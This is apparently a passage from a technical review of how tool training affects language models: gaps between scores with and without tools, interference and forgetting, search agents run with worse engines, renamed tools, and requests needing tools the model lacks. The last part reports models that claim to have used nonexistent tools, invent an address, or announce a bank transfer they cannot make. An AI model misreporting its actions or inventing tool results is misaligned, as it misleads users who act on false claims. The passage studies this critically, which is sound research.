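Part of the difference in gaps between models arises because a model that misses fewer questions without tools leaves less for the tools to fix. GPT-5.5 has a wider gap than Mythos Preview, but in both the gap equals about 18 percent of the questions the model missed without tools. We therefore can't conclude from Fable 5.1's small gap that its training mostly improved the model itself, or from GPT-5.5's large one that it depends on tools.

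Even with that allowance, a model could reach the same pair of scores from very different starting points. The three below are invented examples for a model that ends with Fable 5.1's scores, 60.9 without tools and 65.0 with them.

| Invented start, no tools | Invented start, with tools | Tool-free drift | Tool-induced drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45.0 | 49.1 | +15.9 | 0 |
| 60.9 | 57.0 | 0 | +8.0 |
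| 64.0 | 58.0 | −3.1 | +10.1 |

In the top row, training improved the model but did not change how much its tools helped. In the middle row, it improved only how the model works with tools. In the bottom row, the model lost some of its own ability, and better tool use made up for the loss. All three end with a gap of 4.1 points, so the final gap alone does not show which change occurred. This problem also arises with the zoom models. Qwen3-VL finished with a larger gap than Qwen2.5-VL (4.9 points against 2.0), although its tool-induced drift was negative and Qwen2.5-VL's was strongly positive.

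Comparing successive releases gives only weak evidence. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the score rose 3.1 points without tools and 1.2 points with them, a pattern similar to Qwen3-VL's. But the two releases are not checkpoints from a single tool-training run, and anything else Anthropic changed between them could have affected either score.

"With tools" also covers more than one tool. According to a page of notes titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, Mythos Preview had web search, page fetching, code execution and a procedure that compacted its context every 50,000 tokens, up to a total of 3 million. Part of the gap may therefore exist because the model could work for longer.

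To find out what tool training taught a model of this size, its developer would need to run both tests on the checkpoint from just before that training. Testing whether the tools themselves mattered would require a second model trained on the same questions without tools.

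## What tool training does to other abilities: interference and forgetting

The zoom experiments tested models on the kind of question they had practised. But tool training changes weights that a model also uses for other tasks, so it could improve one ability at the expense of another. Learning to use a tool and learning to reason may hinder each other during training, which is called interference. Training may also lower the model's scores below where they started, which is called forgetting. Interference reduces how much a model gains, so even a lot of it doesn't mean the model has forgotten anything.

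### Six models and one interaction term

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL*, measured interference in search models trained with the Search-R1 recipe. They divided what the model writes into tool-use tokens, which make up its search queries, and reasoning tokens, which are everything else. They trained three copies of the same starting model with reinforcement learning, one on all tokens, one on tool-use tokens only and one on reasoning tokens only. To leave out one type of token, they masked its gradients, much as Search-R1 masks the text of search results.

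Two further variants require no more training, because two models take turns writing one transcript. In one, the starting model reasons and the tool-trained model writes the queries. In the other, the reasoning-trained model reasons and the starting model writes the queries. The sixth variant is the starting model alone.

Each variant answered each question 50 times. Li and colleagues convert the share of right answers, s, into a logit, z = ln(s / (1 − s)), which is 0 at 50 percent and grows without limit as s approaches 100 percent. They treat each logit as a sum of effects, which the table labels B for the starting model, T for tool use and R for reasoning. BT and BR are the extra effects of letting a trained model write the whole transcript, and TR is the interaction between tool use and reasoning. The percentages are invented.

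| Variant | Sum of effects | Right answers | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | B | 20% | −1.39 |
| Tool-trained model writes only the queries | B + T | 30% | −0.85 |
| Reasoning-trained model writes only the reasoning | B + R | 50% | 0 |
| Tool-trained model writes everything | B + T + BT | 40% | −0.41 |
| Reasoning-trained model writes everything | B + R + BR | 60% | 0.41 |
| Model trained on all tokens | B + T + R + BT + BR + TR | 70% | 0.85 |

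These are six equations with six unknowns. Working down the table gives B = −1.39, T = 0.54, R = 1.39, BT = 0.44, BR = 0.41 and finally TR = −0.54. The interaction term also has a shortcut:

TR = z(all tokens) − z(tool-trained) − z(reasoning-trained) + z(starting model)

The two mixed variants cancel out, so they don't affect the interaction term, TR. Without an interaction, the model trained on all tokens would have answered 80 percent of questions correctly (a logit of 1.39). It answered 70 percent correctly, so TR is negative.

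Li and colleagues found that the term was negative for most questions in the 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 models and in Llama-3.1-8B. They conclude that the two skills compete when they share weights.

### Less gain than the sum

In the invented example, the model trained on all tokens scores highest in the table, 50 points above the starting model. The negative term means only that it improved less than expected from the two separate gains. The real models improved too. An untrained 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model given retrieved passages averaged 27.0 percent across seven question sets, and the instruction-tuned version averaged 33.6 percent after joint training. Li and colleagues kept the search engine running throughout, so their experiment doesn't test whether the model reasons worse without it.

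Some of the negative terms may not reflect competition. Li and colleagues report that they cluster on questions the models usually get right, where there is little room to improve. Suppose the tool-trained and reasoning-trained models each get a question right 50 times out of 50, and the starting model misses it a few times. The model trained on all tokens cannot score higher than 50, so the shortcut formula gives a negative number however good that model is.

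The two kinds of training may also fix the same mistakes. A model that fails because of a poor first query could learn to write a better query, or it could learn to search again when the passages are useless. Either skill is enough to fix the mistake, so learning both adds less than the sum of their separate gains. Masking doesn't separate the two kinds of training either, because training on reasoning tokens changes the same weights that are used to generate queries.

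### Gradients at right angles

To explain the interference, Li and colleagues compared the gradients from reasoning tokens with those from tool-use tokens. Across 16 attempts at a question, gradients from the same type of token pointed in similar directions, while gradients from different types were nearly at right angles. They argue that adding the two produces a compromise direction that suits neither skill.

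But right angles are not opposition. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *WeAct*, give the standard approximation for how a small training step on one skill changes the loss on another, where the loss is the error that training tries to reduce:

change in loss on skill j ≈ −η · (g_j · g_k)

g_j and g_k are the gradients for the two skills, η is the step size, and k is the skill being practised. If the gradients point the same way, practising k also improves j. If they point in opposite directions, practising k makes j worse. If they are at right angles, their dot product is zero, so a small step on k leaves j unchanged.

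Unrelated directions are also nearly at right angles when a model has billions of weights. Two random directions in a space of 3 billion dimensions typically differ from a right angle by about a thousandth of a degree. The measurement does show that training on the two types of token changes the model in different ways, since gradients from the same type were much closer together, but it doesn't show that these changes undo each other.

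Sharing weights could still slow the learning of both skills. Adding two perpendicular gradients preserves both in full, but many optimizers roughly fix the size of a step. If the two gradients are equally long and their sum is scaled to that same length, each skill makes 1/√2, or about 71 percent, of the progress it would make with a separate step. The main training runs lasted only 100 steps, so slower learning could leave a jointly trained model behind at the end. Training it for longer would show whether it catches up.

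### Giving each skill its own adapter

Li and colleagues' remedy, called DART, uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small addition, called an adapter, to each weight matrix. The matrix W becomes W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, training a rank-8 adapter means adjusting about 33,000 weights instead of 4.2 million. DART has one adapter for reasoning and another for tool use, and it switches adapters when the model writes the marker that opens a search.

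| Starting model | Joint training | DART | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, base | 30.3 | 40.5 | +10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | 33.6 | 39.9 | +6.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 35.0 | 41.6 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 39.6 | 42.0 | +2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 44.3 | 46.4 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 48.0 | 49.7 | +1.7 |

The scores are average exact match with search working, over seven question sets for the first five models and four for the last. DART's lead shrinks as the models get larger, although the 14-billion-parameter model also belongs to a newer family. Some of the larger leads may be partly due to weak joint training runs. On Natural Questions, the 7B base model scored only 39.5 with joint training, below the 44.0 that the 3B base model reached.

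A control experiment supports the idea that separation itself helps. A single adapter with as many weights as DART's two combined scored about the same as ordinary joint training, while two entirely separate models scored about the same as DART. DART also answered more questions correctly than the jointly trained model when both read the same passages, and its own searches found the answer more often.

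Another comparison by Li and colleagues is harder to explain by competition. On Natural Questions, the 3B starting model scored 24.8 when the tool-trained model wrote its queries and 37.2 when DART's tool adapter wrote them. They take this as further evidence that joint training degrades each skill. But the tool-trained model had learned from query tokens alone, so reasoning gradients can't have interfered with it. DART's tool adapter had trained alongside a reasoning adapter that was also improving, which may have helped it.

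Freezing the original weights also makes any effect the adapters have on other abilities reversible, because switching off both adapters restores the starting model exactly.

### When a later skill displaces an earlier one

Shi, Yin and colleagues measured something closer to forgetting, though with SFT instead of reinforcement learning. They trained one shared adapter on a frozen Qwen3-32B to plan, search and write reports, one skill at a time, and repeated the training for all six orders. They scored each skill by how often the model's top choice for the next token matched the token in the example transcript.

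| Skill | Gain from its own training (points) | Lost during later training (points) | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 14.3 | 1.8 | 13% |
| Search | 6.8 | 1.7 | 25% |
| Writing | 3.1 | 1.5 | 49% |

These figures come from an adapter of rank 96. An adapter of rank 32, with a third as many weights, lost about the same amount, so limited capacity doesn't explain the losses. Conflicting gradients aren't a simple explanation either, because in a separate run that trained the three skills together, most pairs of gradients pointed partly in the same direction. Shi, Yin and colleagues suggest that the gradient for a skill becomes small once the model has learned it, and that later updates can then harm the skill through effects that the approximation above leaves out.

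Even so, every skill ended higher than it was before training. The model lost part of what it had just learned, and this test doesn't show whether it also lost any abilities it originally had.

### General ability before and after tool training

CARL's scores on general benchmarks barely changed after reinforcement learning. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) reports a similar result for SHARP, a reinforcement learning method that trains one model to act as both a planner and the workers that search and run code for it. After training on about 6,000 MuSiQue questions, the system's MMLU score rose from 93.0 to 94.7 percent. Training on the same data with MATPO, a rival method, resulted in a score of 94.0 percent.

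The paper attributes the lack of forgetting to SHARP's more precise rewards for individual workers. But MATPO, which gives all workers the same reward, showed no loss either, so the scores don't support that explanation. It is also unclear whether the evaluation was tool-free, because the baseline is the untrained planner with its workers and the test description doesn't mention turning search off. If the workers could look up answers, a steady score is only weak evidence that the model itself retained its knowledge.

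The results from imitation are less reassuring. In *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis*, Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used SFT to train Qwen3-8B-Base on several collections of tool-use transcripts. Most collections raised scores on GSM8K, the science questions of ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, but every collection lowered scores on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. The paper's own collection, GAIS, did best on all five tests.

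They interpret this as better reasoning at some cost in knowledge. The results don't divide neatly that way, because HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA both draw on everyday common sense, yet their scores moved in opposite directions. The starting model also matters. A base model has been trained to continue text but not to act as an assistant, so almost any good set of worked examples may improve its answers. An instruction-tuned model has already had assistant training, so it has less to gain from such examples and more to lose.

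The largest losses appear in the *WeAct* experiments, which started from Qwen3-32B, a model that already followed instructions well. Shi, Yin and colleagues trained this model by SFT on 6,962 transcripts of research tasks, then disabled all external tools for the general tests. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, IFEval checks whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit, and HumanEval asks for short Python programs. The first score column shows the average over eight research benchmarks with tools working.

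| Qwen3-32B | Research, tools on | MMLU-Pro, tools off | IFEval, tools off | HumanEval, tools off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.1 | 58.0 | 77.8 | 90.9 |
| SFT, all weights | 42.8 | 46.4 | 62.7 | 84.6 |
| SFT, one adapter | 38.7 | 57.4 | 74.9 | 86.0 |
| SFT, separate adapters used in a fixed order | 45.5 | 59.0 | 74.3 | 88.4 |

Training all the weights raised scores on research tasks by almost 10 points but lowered them by 11.60 points on MMLU-Pro and 15.16 on IFEval. By the definition used here, the model clearly failed to preserve its capabilities, and it is larger than most of the models in the other experiments. However, we can't tell from these scores whether it lost knowledge or learned a new habit. For example, a model that has learned to answer everything like a research agent could break a word limit it still understands.

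All three trained versions in the table used SFT, yet they lost between 0 and 11.6 points on MMLU-Pro, so SFT alone doesn't determine how much a model forgets. The single adapter forgot little but learned less about research. The separate adapters learned the most without lowering the MMLU-Pro score, perhaps because each made a smaller change to the model.

These results fit the view that reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT, but they are a poor test of it. The full SFT run used a peak learning rate 40 times as high as CARL's and went through its data five times. The models, data and benchmarks differ too.

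### Questions gained and lost during one run

In *Agentic-OPD*, Bian, Gong and colleagues (2026) tracked individual questions through one reinforcement learning run. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to search on HotpotQA for 500 steps, saved a checkpoint every five steps and tested all 100 checkpoints on the same held-out questions, with search working. The final checkpoint solved 2,808 questions, although 4,553 were each solved by at least three checkpoints.

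At least 1,745 questions had three or more successes during training and a failure at the end. Bian and colleagues call this capability forgetting, but much of it could be luck. If each checkpoint has an independent 5 percent chance of answering a hard question correctly, there is an 88 percent chance that at least three of 100 checkpoints will do so. A failure at the end would then not show that the model had lost an ability. Bian and colleagues always took the model's most probable next token, which removes the randomness of sampling, but small changes in the weights can still change an uncertain answer. Questions that the model solved at nearly every checkpoint for a long stretch, and then stopped solving, would be better evidence of forgetting.

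Bian and colleagues then tried to recover the lost answers by on-policy distillation. The model makes its own attempts, and an older checkpoint, the teacher, supplies its probabilities for each next token. Training moves the model towards the teacher only on failed attempts at questions where the teacher does better. On 2,000 questions, Qwen3-4B regained 60 answers but lost 45 that it had been getting right. The net gain of 15 has a one-sided p-value of about 0.09 by the paired test described earlier, and Bian and colleagues had picked the best checkpoint using these same questions.

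On separate test sets, the method raised average scores by 2.6 to 7.4 points for three models whose ordinary training had levelled off, so some useful behaviour from earlier in the run was recoverable. None of the tests were tool-free. The results therefore show that reinforcement learning can make a search agent gain some abilities and lose others, but not whether the model lost abilities it has without tools.

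### Why training on a model's own outputs forgets less

A fair comparison of SFT and reinforcement learning has to use the same starting model and the same new task. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) did this with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use. When the two methods reached similar scores on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had kept more of their earlier abilities.

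The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point, measured on the new task's questions. A curve based on this divergence accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with image classifiers, and 71 percent in the language models. The type of training mattered mainly because it affected the size of the divergence.

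Their argument is that reinforcement learning selects among responses the model already produces, which keeps the drift small. A simplified case shows why. Suppose the starting model π answers a question correctly in 40 percent of its attempts, and training keeps only those correct attempts and teaches the model to reproduce them in the same proportions. The new model q gives each correct response 1/0.4, or 2.5, times its old probability, so

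D_KL(q ‖ π) = ln(1/0.4) ≈ 0.92

No other model that always answers correctly is closer to π by this measure. Suppose SFT instead uses correct transcripts from a larger model, written in a way that π would produce only 1 percent of the time. A model that copies them perfectly is also always right, but its divergence from π is at least ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6, which is five times as large.

By this account, the harm comes from unfamiliar examples, not from imitation itself. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the image classifiers by constructing the correct labels that required the least drift. Classifiers trained with SFT on those labels forgot even less than those trained with reinforcement learning.

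In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found that Llama and Qwen models forgot less with reinforcement learning than with SFT. They attributed the advantage to training on the model's own outputs rather than to the KL penalty in the training objective. That would help explain why the zoom models improved without the tool even though their training had no KL penalty, and why CARL's very weak penalty may not have mattered much.

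The Countdown experiment also fits this explanation, since the small model did better without a calculator after imitating its own transcripts than after imitating a larger model's. But the two models also called the calculator at different rates in those transcripts, so the source of the transcripts may not fully explain the difference.

Training a model on its own outputs doesn't protect all of its abilities. After on-policy distillation, Qwen3-4B failed 45 of the 1,105 questions it had previously answered correctly. Reinforcement learning can also quickly remove behaviour that the reward discourages, as when search models stopped reporting that they had no answer. *RL's Razor* measures drift on the new task's prompts, so for a search agent it could miss changes on prompts that mention no tool. Search-R1's drift penalty can miss them too.

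Repeating the *WeAct* run that lost 11.60 points on MMLU-Pro could test the explanation on a larger model. Most of that run's transcripts came from a public collection. Repeating the run with successful transcripts from Qwen3-32B itself, at the same learning rate and for the same number of passes, would show how much of the loss came from the source of the transcripts.

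## Search agents trained or tested with a worse search engine

The search agents described so far mostly trained with a working search engine. Jin, Yoon and colleagues varied the engine's quality by training four copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Base using the Search-R1 method, each with a different engine over the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia. One engine returned random passages. Another, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the query. The other two were dense retrievers, which turn queries and passages into lists of numbers and look for close matches. One compared the query with every passage, and the other used a faster approximate search that misses some good matches.

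| Engine in training and testing | Retrieval recall (percent) | Average EM over seven question sets |
|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 0.0 | 24.1 |
| BM25 | 17.6 | 35.2 |
| Dense, approximate | 26.1 | 37.9 |
| Dense, exact | 30.4 | 43.0 |

The approximate dense engine had the better average, but BM25 beat it on HotpotQA (40.4 against 37.2) and 2WikiMQA (37.0 against 28.7). BM25 also had the higher recall on both.

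The model that received random passages soon stopped searching. The BM25 model searched more and more as training went on, while the dense models made a moderate number of calls. One test question asked which Hells Angel stabbed a man at a 1969 rock concert. The model trained on random passages answered from memory, wrongly placing the killing at Woodstock and naming "Manson". The BM25 model searched three times, got the same unhelpful passage about the Rolling Stones twice, and also answered wrongly. The model with the exact dense engine found an article on the killing with its first search and correctly named Alan Passaro.

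### Why one reward produces both responses

All four models had the same outcome reward, which puts no price on a search. Suppose a model answers correctly from memory with probability m, and with probability a once it has found the right passage. A search finds that passage with probability q, and a useless passage lowers the model's accuracy by d. One search then changes the chance of a right answer by

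q·a + (1 − q)(m − d) − m = q(a − m + d) − d

In an invented example, a model answers 25% of questions correctly from memory and 75% when a search returns a useful passage, while a useless passage lowers its accuracy by 5 percentage points. If the search engine returns random passages, none are useful, so searching lowers accuracy by 5 points and training discourages it. If 18% of searches return a useful passage, which is close to BM25's recall, searching raises accuracy by about 5 points. At 30%, it raises accuracy by 11.5 points.

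A weak engine can also lead to more searches than a strong one. If the first search fails, a second is worth trying because it may succeed and carries no penalty. A model that can search up to three times and stops once it finds the passage makes 1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² searches on average, where q is the chance that each search finds it. That average is 2.5 when q is 0.18 and 2.2 when q is 0.30.

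If random passages did no harm, d would be zero and there would be no reason for training to discourage searching. The quick drop in searching therefore suggests that the passages lowered accuracy early in training, or that searching had some other disadvantage, such as using up one of the model's limited actions.

### The grid of training and test engines

Each model in the table above used the same engine in training and testing, so the 18.9-point gap between the first and last rows combines the effects of training with a worse engine and testing with one. In a separate test on 512 questions from three sets, Jin, Yoon and colleagues swapped engines after training and added Google as a fourth test engine. The grid below gives the scores on one set, Bamboogle, whose 125 questions each require combining facts. The score for random passages in both training and testing comes from the main experiment.

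| Training engine | Test: random | Test: BM25 | Test: approximate | Test: exact | Test: Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.4 | – | – | – | – |
| BM25 | – | 28.0 | 43.2 | 42.4 | 49.6 |
| Dense, approximate | – | 24.0 | 40.0 | 44.0 | 52.8 |
| Dense, exact | **missing** | 31.2 | 40.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |

The test engine affected scores far more than the training engine did. The model trained with BM25 scored 28.0 with BM25 but 42.4 with the exact dense engine, the same as the model trained with that engine. Training with BM25 didn't make the model perform better with BM25 either. With so few questions, each score has a 95 percent interval of about ±9 points, so the results don't rule out a moderate effect of training.

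The other two question sets are less informative. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, every combination scored between 27 and 33 percent. A good engine hardly helped there, so GPQA is a weak test of what happens when an agent loses one. On SimpleQA, which asks for single facts, the average score was 58 percent with Google and 25 percent with BM25.

Jin, Yoon and colleagues conclude that search agents are generally robust to a change of engine, but their evidence covers only engines that work. The cell most relevant to graceful degradation, for a model trained with a good engine and tested with random passages, is marked as missing. A model trained on useful results might answer from memory, rely on the random passages, or keep searching until it runs out of actions.

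*DeepStress* (2026) degrades the retrieved documents by controlled amounts and separates wrong answers from expressions of uncertainty and from attempts that use up their tool calls. It also checks whether agents notice the degradation and mention it. Filling the missing cell would require running such a test on the exact-engine model above, and preferably on its starting checkpoint too.

The empty cells in the first row are easier to guess, because the model trained on random passages no longer searches and so gains nothing from a better engine. Even with the exact dense engine, it would probably stay near 24 percent on the seven sets, about 19 points below a model that had learned to use that engine.

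### Search-R1 without search

A tool-free score for Search-R1 gives a point of comparison for the missing result. Jin, Zeng and colleagues included a baseline trained on the same questions with no search engine, and *AdaSearch* later tested the released Search-R1 model answering from memory alone. All the scores below are averages over the same seven question sets.

| Qwen2.5-7B model | Search in the test | Average EM |
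|---|---|---|
| Untrained, answering directly | None | 18.1 |
| Trained without search | None | 27.6 |
| Trained with random passages | Random passages | 24.1 |
| Released Search-R1 | None | 27.6 |
| Released Search-R1 | Working | 39.4 |

Search-R1 matched the model trained without search, so this comparison shows no sign of tool dependence. The zoom models gave a similar result. The score for Search-R1 with random passages is missing. If the model ignored those passages completely, it would score about 27.6, and any lower score would measure the harm they do. Because Search-R1 always searches, it would get random passages on every question.

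The model trained with a search tool that returned random passages scored 3.5 points lower than the one trained without search, and it scored lower on all seven test sets. Each figure comes from a single training run, but a lower score makes sense because the model had to use part of its training to learn not to search.

Most of the rise from 18.1 to 27.6 may come from answer format rather than gain transfer. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison in which GPT-4.1 judged the answers, so a correct answer in different words could still count. On the same seven collections, the untrained model averaged 24.7 percent without search and a model trained without search averaged 26.7, a gain of 2 points instead of 9.5. The training data differed, but the untrained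 model's much higher score under lenient marking suggests that exact match had penalised its wording.

*MMSearch-R1* (2025) reports that training an image model to search increased the share of questions it answered correctly without searching, and attributes this partly to better recall. That share can also rise because the model searches less often on questions it could already answer, so measuring it doesn't replace a test with search removed.

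*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports scores for larger systems with all search tools disabled. On BrowseComp, a test of hard web research, MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5 without search and 73.0 with it, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4 without search and 69.8 with it. The two agents' scores are close with search, but MiniMax M2.5 scores more than twice as high without it. As with the scores on Humanity's Last Exam, measuring the effect of training would require testing checkpoints from before it.

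### A standard corpus with missing evidence

Even the usual training search engine can't retrieve needed evidence for many questions. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, compared the 2018 Wikipedia collection with the supporting documents listed for three question sets and found 295,331 of those documents missing. Of their 9,000 training questions, 3,321 had evidence that no search could retrieve.

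Many of these questions still affected training. Using the Search-R1 method, Qwen3-8B answered 1,697 of them correctly at least once. It answered 831 of those correctly on every attempt, so GRPO gave all those attempts a score of zero. It answered the other 866, about a tenth of the training set, correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. Training on these 866 reinforced correct answers that probably came from memory, along with any fruitless searches that preceded them.

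Zhao and colleagues added the missing documents and retrained the model. They also trained on only the 5,679 questions that both versions of the collection could support. The scores below are averages over five test sets, and every test used the repaired collection.

| Training questions | Collection in training | Average EM |
|---|---|---|
| All 9,000 | Repaired | 49.5 |
| 5,679 with evidence in both | Repaired | 46.1 |
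| 5,679 with evidence in both | Incomplete | 45.8 |
| All 9,000 | Incomplete | 43.7 |

Two differences account for most of the 5.8-point gap between the top and bottom rows. When the evidence for the 3,321 questions was available, leaving those questions out of training lowered the score by 3.4 points, which is the value of having more usable training data. Putting them back without their evidence lowered the score by another 2.1 points, so it was better to leave them out. That 2.1-point drop is small enough that another training run might change it.

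Zhao and colleagues' model trained on the repaired collection scored 49.5 with that collection and 39.9 with the incomplete one. This is a mild version of the missing experiment, in which a model trained with a good search engine is tested with one that returns nothing useful. But the incomplete collection still contains evidence for many questions, and without a tool-free score we can't tell how much of the drop came from distracting results and how much from lost information.

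### Judging whether a search has found enough

A model that could tell when its results were inadequate might handle a bad engine better. Lee and colleagues trained for this with a method called SARL. After the model gives an answer, it reviews its own transcript in a fresh context and lists what the question requires, what the search has established and what is still missing. If it judges the search incomplete, the software returns the review to the original transcript and the model continues. This review happens only during training. The reward is

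R = r_final · 0.8^(n − 1) + 0.5 · r_assess

where r_final is the reward for the final answer and n is the number of reviews. The second term depends on what happened to the answer after a review. r_assess is 1 if the answer ended up right, −0.1 if it stayed wrong, and −2 if a right answer became wrong. The shrinking first term discourages the model from relying on repeated reviews.

With search working, SARL averaged 42.9 percent over ten benchmarks, compared with 34.2 percent for Search-R1 trained on the same data. Its searches also found more of the relevant documents as training went on. Lee and colleagues found that two rival methods, which make the model write reflections during the search, became unstable when allowed up to 32 turns. One of them, AutoRefine, ended up making fewer than one search per question.

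None of these tests used a search engine that returned nothing useful. SARL's reward has no term for correctly concluding that the evidence can't be found. During training, a verdict of "incomplete" sends the model back to search, which helps when a better query exists but not when every query returns irrelevant results.

### When the tool works but its name changes

Renaming a tool changes its interface but not its output, the reverse of swapping search engines. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) renamed tools to test whether a model reads a tool's description or relies on the name it saw in training. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one with SFT and one with GRPO, to answer questions about places in Beijing using 12 tools. The database contained invented names and phone numbers, so the models couldn't answer from memory.

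They changed one tool at a time, either a distance calculator, a coordinate lookup or a ticket-price calculator. In one test they gave the tool a synonymous name, and in another a random identifier such as "Tool_a2fb". In a third, they kept the old name but changed its description to rule out the old use, and gave the job to a tool with a new name. The table shows what share of its normal accuracy each final model kept, with the tools in the order above.

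| Change | After reinforcement learning (percent) | After SFT (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Synonymous name | 100.0, 100.4, 96.0 | 99.2, 91.7, 95.4 |
| Random identifier | 96.2, 99.6, 86.7 | 73.2, 83.2, 81.2 |
| Old name kept, old use forbidden | 74.6, 80.5, 70.4 | 62.7, 69.3, 49.6 |

The model trained by reinforcement learning held up better than the SFT model in every case, though it still had serious trouble when a familiar name was given a new meaning. The drop in accuracy over all questions understates the damage to questions that need the changed tool, because many test questions don't need it. When the distance calculator was given a random name, the SFT model's accuracy over all questions fell by 22 points. About 28 percent of the dataset's questions are about distances. If the test has the same mix and all the losses were on those questions, the SFT model lost the right answer on more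 than three quarters of them, and the RL model on about one in eight.

Reporting accuracy as a share of normal accuracy can also make a weak model look better than it is. In the forbidden-use test, a checkpoint with only 40 steps of reinforcement learning kept 92.4 and 93.5 percent of its normal accuracy on the first two tools, far more than the final model did. But the checkpoint normally solved only 54 percent of the questions, compared with 91 percent for the final model, and the final model still gave more right answers after the change.

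Lv and colleagues say that SFT makes models rely more on names as training continues, but their scores don't support this for the second half of training. The SFT model kept a larger share of its accuracy at step 800 than at step 400 on all three tools, both with random identifiers and in the forbidden-use test. They also trained it with a learning rate 30 times that of the other model, so differences between the two can't be attributed to imitation alone.

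Imitation-trained models can nevertheless fail badly after a trivial change. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) tested AgentLM-7B on a simulated shopping site and found that renaming its only two actions from "search" and "click" to "find" and "press" cut its reward from 78.9 to 5.5. The SFT model in the Beijing test lost little when a tool was given a synonymous name, but it still had 11 familiar tools, while AgentLM had none. After further training to match its original behaviour under changed names, AgentLM's reward with "find" and "press" rose to 76.0, so the unfamiliar names had only kept it from using an ability it still had.

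## Requests that need a tool the model does not have

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested requests for which the model had no suitable tool, whereas models in the Beijing test always had one, even if its name had changed. The right response was to say that no suitable tool was available. Reinforcement learning on tool calls raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's failure rate from 34.8 to 90.2 percent when it had no tools, and from 54.7 to 100 percent when it had only an irrelevant one.

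### The two tests

The benchmark, SimpleToolHalluBench, covers 296 tools for tasks such as web search, bank transfers and laboratory work. ChatGPT-4o wrote two requests for each tool, and human reviewers removed any that a model could partly answer from memory.

In the no-tool test, each request names a tool that the model doesn't have. One request was to find the address of the Blue Elephant Restaurant using get_restaurant_address. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct claimed to have used the tool and gave the address as 123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA.

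In the distractor test, the request describes a task without naming a tool, and the prompt offers one tool that can't do it. For example, a driver wants to switch to another highway because of road construction, but the only tool updates the calibration of the car's sensors. The trained model reasoned that a newer calibration might help choose the best route.

Yin and colleagues call these failures tool hallucination. A response fails if it says the missing tool exists, calls it, makes up a replacement, uses the distractor or simply answers the request. It passes if it says the tool is unavailable or only shows how someone with the tool might call it. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, judges each response.

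### Why ordinary benchmarks missed the change

Yin and colleagues followed the ReCall training method, which uses GRPO and an outcome reward. They trained only on SynTool, a set of artificial tasks whose prompts list the tools needed to solve them.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Before training | After ReCall training |
|---|---|---|
| Failures with no tool | 34.8% | 90.2% |
| Failures with an irrelevant tool | 54.7% | 100% |
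| IFEval (following instructions) | 62.4 | 59.8 |
| BFCL, multi-turn tool calling | 13.6 | 23.5 |
| Reward on new SynTool tasks | 0.22 | 0.45 |

Of the experiments described so far, this one has the largest gap between ordinary benchmark scores and behaviour without the right tool. Training made benchmark scores slightly worse for instruction-following and much better for tool calling, but the pass rate on requests that needed a missing tool fell from about 65 percent to about 10 percent. A developer who looked only at the benchmarks would not see that training had removed most of an ability the model already had.

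IFEval couldn't reveal this because, like the four benchmarks in CARL's preservation test, it doesn't require outside tools. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) includes multi-turn tasks with a missing tool, but they make up only a quarter of its usual multi-turn average, so a model can get worse at them while that average rises.

### Calling a missing tool and inventing its output

The 90.2 percent includes both calls to missing tools and made-up results, which can have very different consequences. When asked to transfer $500 with a function it didn't have, the ReCall model wrote the function call and said it would transfer the money, but it didn't report that the transfer had gone through. The starting model, however, made up a restaurant address that a user might act on.

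ReCall trains a model to write a call and wait for the reply, so much of the increase may consist of calls with no invented results. The Countdown model similarly kept calling its calculator after the experimenters switched it off. In a working system, a call to a missing function would normally return an error message, and the model might then recover, but SimpleToolHalluBench ends after one response. Yin and colleagues also don't report how many failures were only calls and how many contained invented results.

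The judge's rules also leave room for disagreement, because a response that shows how to call the missing tool can pass, while one that announces the call fails. The bank-transfer response is a borderline case. Yin and colleagues checked some of the verdicts by hand and found that the vast majority agreed with human judgment, but they give no agreement rate. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) needs no judge for such requests because it counts any tool call as a hallucination when no available tool fits. That rule would miss an invented address that came without a call. *ToolHACE* (2026) has a separate label for responses that offer an action no available tool can perform. Using both measures on the ReCall model's responses would show what kind of failure had increased.

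The wording of the distractor prompt probably raises the failure rate too. It tells the model to conduct function calling "if needed" and explains the call format in detail, but it doesn't say what to do if no tool fits. The starting model failed on more than half of these requests. The wording can't explain why the rate then rose to 100 percent, but a model trained only on tasks that the listed tools could solve might easily treat the prompt as an instruction to call a tool.

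### Does reasoning cause the failures?

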